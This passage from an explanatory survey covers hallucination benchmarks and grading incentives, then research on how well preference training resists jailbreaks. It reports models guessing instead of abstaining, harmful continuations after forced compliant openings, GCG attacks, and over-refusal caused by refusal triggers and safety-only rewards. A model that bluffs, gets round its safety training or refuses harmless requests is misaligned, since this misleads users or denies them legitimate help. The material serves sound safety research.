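Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use this last measure in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and call it the "hallucination rate". *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These cannot both be shares of the same total. Under the test's definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly,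 or about 40% of all questions.

None of these measures can show whether B was right to abstain 30 times, because nobody knows what it would have answered. To find this out, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) made models give a best guess after each abstention. On PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises little-known facts, GPT-5 mini abstained on 71% of the questions when told to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Its forced guesses showed that abstaining had prevented 88% of its errors but had also withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right.

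### Tests of factual recall

TruthfulQA (2021) has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. A model trained on web text has seen the popular wrong answer many times and may repeat it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the older tests that current models have saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to separate the leading models.

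OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. Each has one undisputed answer that should not change over time. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. A language-model judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the headline result is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempts:

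$$F=\frac{2\times\text{right}}{\text{questions}+\text{attempts}}$$

Model A's F-score is 120/195, or 62%, and model B's is 110/170, or 65%. The F-score still rewards many guesses. Each extra guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator, so guessing raises the F-score whenever that chance is more than half the current score. For model B, the threshold is about 32%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

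The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher. In results that Haas and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude Opus 4, 34.9 against 28.3. But GPT-4o answered nearly everything and was wrong on about 63% of all questions, while Claude Opus 4 abstained on most and was wrong on about 16%. If each wrong answer had lost a point, GPT-4o would have scored −28 and Claude Opus 4 would have scored +3.

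Wei and colleagues also used SimpleQA to measure calibration. They first asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and compared it with how often the answers were right. The models consistently overstated their confidence. They then asked each question 100 times and found that answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the answers' frequency roughly matched their accuracy.

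The original SimpleQA is now dated. Haas and colleagues at Google found that it included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, as well as answers that reputable sources contradicted. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, and dates now make up 22% of the answers, down from 33%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. The best model in their 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures measure only recall from memory. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as web search scored almost perfectly, so the test is of little use for evaluating an assistant that can look things up.

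The questions in FACTS Parametric, the recall part of Google's FACTS suite, reflect what many users ask about. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Wikipedia must support every answer, so the model has probably seen the fact in training. If it answers wrongly, it is more likely to have failed to recall the fact than never to have encountered it. The suite's developers also filtered out questions that models found easy. Such filtering is common, so a 40% error rate on a recall test doesn't imply that 40% of an assistant's everyday answers are false.

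AA-Omniscience was designed to account for abstention. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other professional fields. A language-model agent generated them from authoritative sources. The tested model has no tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident and told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Model A would score 25 and model B would score 40.

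Jackson and colleagues found in November 2025 that only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Scores on the original questions then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in a later table from Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

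In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions from *AA-Omniscience* that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on version 1.1 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores on the public and private questions are almost the same across 86 models, which is some evidence that developers have not trained models on the public ones.

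The published figures also show roughly how two of these models got their scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, or about two thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. So the most accurate model is still not the one that is best at withholding wrong answers, as in the example of A and B.

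Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its score is at most 46, so its accuracy is at most about 48%. In the older table, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but it is a very small model that probably abstained on almost everything.

### Tests of faithfulness to documents

FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document, a task such as summarizing it or answering a question about it, and an instruction to use only that document. Language-model judges first check whether the answer addresses the request, then whether the document supports everything in the answer. Without the first check, a model could score well by copying an accurate but irrelevant sentence from the document.

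Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score on the FACTS suite, at 68.8%. But the suite also covers recall, search and questions about images, so a low overall score doesn't necessarily mean a model is unfaithful to documents.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard with a narrower task. Each model summarises a set of documents, and a purpose-built classifier estimates whether each summary is consistent with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the classifier marks as inconsistent. Because a model can avoid errors by declining to write a summary, Vectara also publishes how often each model wrote one.

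Summarising is easier to check than answering questions from retrieved documents, because the model always has the right text and never has to detect that the answer is missing. A low hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard is therefore only partial evidence of how an assistant will behave when its retriever fetches the wrong page.

### Why pretraining leaves errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some false statements even if the training text contains none, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing them.

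To explain the first part, they compare writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a cut-off, and rejecting the rest. The cut-off is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

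$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text.

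The proof handles the two kinds of mistake separately. If the model accepts some of the falsehoods, each of them has a probability above the cut-off, so the model must generate them at a rate at least equal to their share of all falsehoods. For true statements that the model rejects, the proof uses calibration. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. The few true statements below the cut-off can hold very little of that probability, so most of it must go to falsehoods. The factor of 2 arises because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the test.

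A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test items must therefore give a false date at least 19% of the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new.

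Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted correctly. Training text also contains falsehoods, which a model can copy.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, which always favours a guess over "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while developers compete on benchmarks like these, and that the benchmarks themselves should change.

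Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when it is more confident than the threshold. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

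| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 − 35 = 25 | 55 − 15 = 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 − 105 = −45 | 55 − 45 = 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 − 315 = −255 | 55 − 135 = −80 |

At a threshold of 0.75, model A loses points overall because only 63% of its attempts are right, while model B gains points because 79% of its attempts are right. Model A scores higher than model B only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a quarter of a point, which corresponds to a threshold below 0.2.

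The table assumes that each model gives the same answers at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions so that a model can adjust, answering more questions at 0.5 than at 0.9. The AA-Omniscience score uses the same penalty as a threshold of 0.5, but its instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, only tell the model to be confident, without giving a number.

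### Objections and replies

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model, so no reform of grading can eliminate it. For any list of models, they construct a set of correct answers such that each model gets at least one input wrong. They add that no program can solve certain problems in every case, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

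Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. As a counterexample to inevitability in general, they describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

The disagreement is mostly about whether abstention counts as an error. In Mohsin and colleagues' proof about whether programs stop, the model has to answer yes or no. In their other construction, any output that differs from the correct answer counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Their results show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods when it is free to abstain. They also agree that right-or-wrong grading encourages fabrication.

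Choosing the threshold is a more practical problem. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the question and the user. But they argue that an explicit threshold allows fair grading even if it is arbitrary. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and differences in the size of errors.

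Penalties can also make a useless model look good. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would score zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Even the model in that group that abstained the most attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy alongside the score, which makes a model that always abstains easy to spot.

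It is also unclear whether models follow the scoring rule when they are told it. Zong and colleagues told models they would get one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence figure and added some principles about honesty. On PopQA, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%. A well-calibrated model that followed the payoffs would have had an error rate below 30%, so GPT-5 mini seems to have followed them only partly. For this model, the researchers got a slightly lower error rate, 32%, by ignoring the payoffs and discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence.

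Giving a model access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. They wanted mainstream rankings to take abstention into account, and this has begun to happen to some extent. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in version 4.2 of its general Intelligence Index, so a model that guessed freely could rank lower on a leaderboard that developers watch.

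### Errors in answer keys and by judges

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's answer key by having a third person answer 1,000 of its questions. The judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers found that 15 of these were actually right, 13 were the third person's own mistakes, and 28 came from faulty questions, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. They therefore put the key's error rate at about 3%.

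A 3% error rate in the answer key matters little when models get half the questions wrong, but much more as they improve. Suppose a model knows every answer, and the key is wrong for 3 questions in 100. Its measured accuracy is 97%, but its error rate among questions not marked correct is 3 out of 3, or 100%. With a threshold of 0.9, the faulty key lowers its score from 100 to 70.

The judge's instructions can also change the score. The original SimpleQA judge required numbers to match the answer key to the last significant figure, so it marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle wrong when the key had 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues instead accepted numerical answers within a range. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

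Judges are fairly reliable on clear answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the judge on only two. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Many were hedged, claimed that the information did not exist, or added details to a correct answer. Hedging is a particular problem because a model could list several candidates and get credit if one is right. The revised grading instructions count such an answer as not attempted unless the model commits to one candidate. Preference training can change how often a model hedges, so testers who compare a model before and after training need to check the judge on both sets of answers.

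The choice of judge also affects the measurement. Jackson and colleagues tested four language models as judges and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most with human graders. Kalai and colleagues warn that a language model judge may sometimes accept a convincing wrong answer, which would again reward guessing.

Faithfulness tests give a judge more chances to make a mistake, because it has to check many claims against a long text. Suppose each of a model's summaries contains 20 claims, all supported by the document, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of supported claims. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that it flags at least one claim in a given summary. The model's measured hallucination rate would then be 3% if the test reports the share of claims flagged, but 46% if it reports the share of summaries with at least one flagged claim.

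## Does preference training protect against jailbreaks?

Preference training teaches a model to refuse most plainly worded harmful requests. It protects much less against requests that attackers have disguised or optimised. Researchers explain this gap in four ways. Training a model to be helpful can work against training it to be safe. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. It may also change little beyond the first few words of an answer. Finally, preference training makes harmful answers rare but does not remove them, and one group argues from this that jailbreaks are unavoidable.

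### What preference training achieves

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared two chat models with their pretrained versions on 330 plain harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and its chat version gave none. For Gemma 7B, the rate was 85.4% for the pretrained model and 2.1% for the chat version. These results are dated, and they combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

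In another older experiment, reported in *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) isolated the effect of preference training. They tested an SFT-only model on HarmBench before and after training it with DPO on a public preference dataset. DPO lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for plain requests from 32.3% to 27.5%. The average over plain requests and ten kinds of attack fell only from 44.5% to 42.0%, and five of the ten attacks succeeded more often after DPO. The dataset contained both harmless and harmful prompts, so the experiment tested ordinary preference training rather than training aimed at safety.

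DPO can even fit its training pairs without changing what the model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one of them, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, yet its freely written answers stayed the same. The DPO loss only measures change relative to the reference model, as in the worked example earlier, so a model can score almost perfectly in training and still have a strong tendency to comply. This model was tiny and its dataset small, but developers of other models also need to test what their models write.

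### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

If disguised requests succeed by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, then extra training on helpfulness should make a model easier to jailbreak.

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) mixed general preference data into a safety dataset. Every mixture left the model with a higher attack success rate than safety data alone. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in OPT-350M, a very small model. SFT raised its share of harmless answers from 42% to 48%. Adding DPO then raised helpfulness from 56% to 66%, but harmlessness fell to 44%. That four-point drop may be noise.

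Training for safety alone causes the opposite problem, excessive refusal. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on harmful prompts and rewarded it for safe answers. The reward soon reached its maximum, the answers got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Because a refusal always earns the full safety reward, this training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

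The idea that safety training covers too few kinds of input has weaker support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more or less likely, so safety training probably won't carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested this directly on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5. All four models had already been through their developers' preference training, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more.

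The researchers collected 2,949 harmful requests and expanded them with 20 attack styles, such as role-play and rewording in the past tense. They kept nine of the styles and three topic groups out of the training data. Then they ran the training prompts through each model, kept its harmful answers, and paired each one with a safe answer from another model. This gave 2,153 to 6,410 preference pairs per model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the results. It agreed with human labellers about 78% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

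DPO on these pairs lowered the attack success rate on unseen topics and attack styles by 10% to 30% (apparently percentage points). For most models, the first 2,000 pairs gave most of the benefit, and training an 8B model on that many cost about $3. The gains depended more on model family than on size. For example, after 1,000 pairs, Llama 8B was safer than Qwen 72B. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also found that the effects of DPO carried over well, in its case from training on one area of harm to safety in general.

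In Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' experiment, adding more training examples had a significant effect, but including more attack styles or topics did not. This suggests that narrow coverage was not the main problem. However, the test was static and used published attack templates, whereas an adaptive attacker can keep looking for whatever the training missed. One attack family also appeared in both the training and test data, in different variants. The most successful attack styles differed from model to model, so developers cannot rely on a list of another model's weak spots.

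### Shallow safety alignment

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" when Qi and colleagues tested it with harmful requests. When they forced the pretrained model, which has no safety training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned in pretraining that text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its visible effect by changing only how answers begin.

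Qi and colleagues found signs that safety alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of a chat model's answer. For each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chat model's next-token predictions and the pretrained model's. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

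The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening:

$$\pi(\text{answer}\mid x)=\pi(\text{opening}\mid x)\times\pi(\text{rest}\mid x,\text{opening})$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 50% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of a harmful continuation after such an opening at 80%. The model now gives the harmful answer 0.08% of the time, which looks very safe. But if an attack gets the model to begin with a compliant opening, it will still continue with the harmful answer 80% of the time. Many machine-optimised attacks search for an input that makes such an opening likely.

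Ordinary training does little to change the later tokens of a response. People who write example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores only answers that the model being trained produces. Once those answers all open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalised for a harmful continuation.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In SFT, the push that a training token gives to its own score is proportional to one minus its current probability. If "I" has a 2% chance of opening an answer, the push is 0.98. If a later word in the refusal already has a 95% chance because of the words before it, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as large. Lyu and colleagues show that DPO's updates break down into similar terms. They prove that if the starting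 model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then the gradient of its predictions at those positions is at most

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

at the start of training, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the later predictions barely move.

Real models do not meet that condition. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the limit is $C$, which would hold for any model. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, and the measurements are only weaker evidence for the same mechanism. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) independently attributes shallow alignment to training signals that are strong for early tokens and fade for later ones.

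Qi and colleagues also tested whether it would help to train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They mixed 256 safety examples with ordinary instructions and trained Llama 2 7B Chat further. Half of the safety examples opened with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before turning into a refusal, and the rest refused immediately.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat (2024) | ASR before | ASR after |
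|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The results in the first two rows were expected, because the new examples had exactly that form. The improvements against GCG and varied sampling are better evidence that shallowness was a cause, since the training did not include those attacks. But GCG still worked on nearly one request in five, so shallowness was not the only cause. The comparison also leaves out role-play and disguised requests, where the model may never recognise the request as harmful.

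Shallow alignment is also easy to undo by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations, its ASR on plain harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. It rose to only 3.2% when they limited how much the first few tokens could change. *When Do Model Internals Help?* compared DPO with methods that steer a model's internal activity. DPO gave the lowest ASR on two attacks, both before and after harmless fine-tuning, but its ASR also had the largest absolute increase.

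Newer work suggests that shallowness comes from particular training recipes rather than from preference training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ordered the safety training in stages and measured how much it lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the baseline training. Staged training therefore made a typical unsafe token at these positions about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model. The baseline made it about 27 times less likely, so it also had some effect deep in the answer.

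Models' internal states also seem to contain information that their answers do not reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, a simple classifier can detect the harm more easily from the model's internal state, if it reads that state at a marker inserted into the text. The problem in that case is getting the model to act on that information.

### A lower bound on jailbreaks

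Su and colleagues ask whether any amount of preference training could rule jailbreaks out. Their proof rests on several assumptions:

- A prompt consists of a concept, such as a topic, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query, and the concept alone determines which answers are possible.
- The trained model still gives meaningful answers, and the harmful answers it learned in pretraining remain possible.
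- By changing the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by up to a distance $\epsilon$.

Under one definition, a model is jailbroken on a concept when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold $p$. At a threshold of 1%, an attacker would need about 100 attempts on average to get one harmful answer.

If a concept has $n$ possible answers, of which $|E_h|$ are harmful, the chance that training produces a model that the attacker can jailbreak on it is at least

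$$1-\gamma_s\,\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big),\qquad a_\epsilon=\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}+\sqrt{n-1}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof treats each way of dividing probability among the $n$ answers as a point in a space, then calculates what fraction of that space gives harmful answers a total probability of at least $p$. This fraction is a sum of binomial probabilities, which $\Phi$ approximates. The term with $\epsilon$ enlarges the harmful region to include every point from which the attacker could reach it. $\gamma_s$ measures how densely training places models in the remaining safe region, compared with placing them at random.

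With 101 possible answers, 21 of them harmful, a threshold of 10%, and no help from rewording ($\epsilon=0$), $a_\epsilon$ is 3.33 and $1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is about 0.00043. If training scattered models at random ($\gamma_s=1$), at least 99.96% of them would be open to a jailbreak. This lower bound drops to about 57% if $\gamma_s$ is 1,000, and above about 2,300 it is negative and therefore uninformative. If the attacker has an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the bound for $\gamma_s=1{,}000$ rises from 57% to about 94%.

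The conclusion in the title of Su and colleagues' theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", follows only if training has not concentrated models deep in the safe region. Safety training aims to produce that concentration, and nobody has measured $\gamma_s$ or $\epsilon$ for a real assistant. The probability in the bound is over the models that training might produce, not over attempts against one finished model, so it can't be compared with a measured ASR.

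The assumption that harmful answers remain possible is more realistic because it matches the ideal RLHF solution, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that is never zero. Su and colleagues also argue that harmful topics usually have many more possible harmful answers than safe ones, because safe answers tend to be variations on a refusal. They acknowledge that their framework may not cover multi-turn conversations and that judgements of harm depend on culture and law.

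### E-RLHF

Su and colleagues blame part of the problem on the penalty term in RLHF. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the SFT model on every prompt, including harmful prompts to which the SFT model might give a harmful answer. Their method, E-RLHF, changes the comparison:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\big]$$

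The only difference from the usual objective is the $x_s$ at the end. For a harmful prompt, $x_s$ is the same prompt with an added instruction to follow community guidelines and ethical standards, while for a harmless prompt it is just $x$. The model still trains on the original harmful prompt, but the penalty now pulls it towards the SFT model's behavior when given the added instruction.

Suppose the SFT model answers a request harmfully 30% of the time, or 3% of the time with the added instruction. Suppose the reward model scores a safe answer 0.3 higher than a harmful one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. In the ideal solution, that gap divides the odds of a harmful answer by about 20. Ordinary RLHF would lower the rate to about 2.1%, and E-RLHF to about 0.15%.

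Su and colleagues tested the DPO version, E-DPO, on the model described earlier.

| ASR (2024) | SFT only | SFT + DPO | SFT + E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, GCG | 59.3% | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| HarmBench, average | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| AdvBench, plain requests | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench, average | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |

E-DPO did at least as well as DPO against every attack. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, it scored 6.6, compared with 6.8 for DPO and 6.3 for SFT alone. Adding the careful instruction to harmless prompts too made the model less safe, so the method depends on identifying the harmful prompts correctly. Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify them. E-DPO improves on DPO with little extra effort, but its average ASR of 37% is still high, and the result doesn't test the lower bound.

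### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same model

Most comparisons of training methods use different models or data, which makes it hard to say what caused a difference. Kim and colleagues controlled for this. They gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B a short round of SFT on examples of reasoning about harmful requests, then continued from that point with more SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and amount of computation for each. They tested the resulting models with four attacks on 400 HarmBench behaviours and checked for over-refusal on XSTest.

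The reinforcement learning used two rewards. For harmful prompts, a moderation classifier scored how safe the answer was. For harmless prompts, including some that only looked harmful, a general preference model scored how helpful it was. Kim and colleagues report that this gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests than SFT, DPO, or some 8B models with other defences. They also found that two rewards worked better than using a single preference reward for every prompt. The study is useful for comparing methods, but its 1.5-billion-parameter model is far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

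Xue and colleagues provide a second comparison, between SFT and reinforcement learning on the same Llama 3 8B model, which had no safety training. Their reinforcement learning used a rule that checked whether each answer was harmful, so it used no preference labels. Both methods used the same harmful requests along with ordinary instructions.

| After training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
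| ASR on three harmful sets | 0% to 1.4% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Refusals, everyday chat prompts | 57% | 7% |
| Refusals, school maths problems | 96% | 0% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench hard subset | nearly 100% | 98% |

Reinforcement learning gave slightly less protection than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but barely affected ordinary use. One likely reason is that SFT trains the model to copy refusals word for word, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and penalises it for drifting from the original model. Neither method taught the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Both attack success rates are rough estimates because they come from phrase matching.

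### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to "refusal triggers", harmless parts of a harmful training request that the model learns to associate with refusing. If a training example asks for help making a fake testimonial video, the model may then treat "can you help me" and "create a video" as reasons to refuse.

Researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, the Llama 3 model refused about 4% of these harmless versions. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary instructions carried four fifths of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. It refused fewer, 45%, when the researchers reworded the harmless versions so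 loosely that little of the original request remained.

In the internal representations of a Llama 2 version with deeper safety training, the harmless test questions that the model refused were, on average, closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is a correlation, but together with the rewording test it is good evidence that the model reacts to surface features that harmful and harmless requests share.

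To fix this, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer the harmless versions helpfully, so that it had to learn what actually distinguished them from the harmful ones. In the earlier SFT results, 248 of these examples reduced over-refusal more than about 22,000 ordinary instructions did. With reinforcement learning, refusals on the hard OR-Bench subset fell from 98% to 57%, still above the 17% measured before safety training. However, ASR rose to between 5% and 25% on the three harmful sets.

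This seems to contradict Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who advise developers not to mix harmless data into safety training. But they based that advice on attack success rate (ASR) alone, which doesn't measure over-refusal. After training on about 4,000 safety pairs, their Llama 3.1 70B model refused more than 20% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the full set and 70% of the hard subset, while Qwen 2.5 72B hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B was both the safest of the four models and the most prone to over-refusal.

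### Reasoning about policies

Newer training methods are meant to fix the causes of these weaknesses. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, the model learns the text of a safety policy and reasons about it before answering. Developers show a reasoning model a request along with the relevant policy, and collect its reasoning and answer. They keep the good examples, remove the policy from the prompt, and use SFT to teach the model to recall it. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a judge model that can see the policy.

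A written policy can cover requests unlike any training example, which should help with gaps in coverage. If the model also reasons before it answers, its decision no longer depends on the first word of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) supports this second point. Its model assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before replying, and the changes from training are spread across the assessment instead of the opening tokens. Overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply accordingly. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models with rewards that a program can verify, also reports changes that last throughout the answer on harmful requests, with little change on general ones.

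However, reasoning gives attackers a new target. Kim and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the start of the model's reasoning, because they think a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it. They report that their reasoning models resisted these attacks better than models without reasoning, but they do not report that the attacks stopped working.

### Safe completions

Refusal is a poor response to many requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as the earlier question about which household cleaners must never be mixed. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can. The training is based on whether the answer is acceptable, rather than whether the request is.

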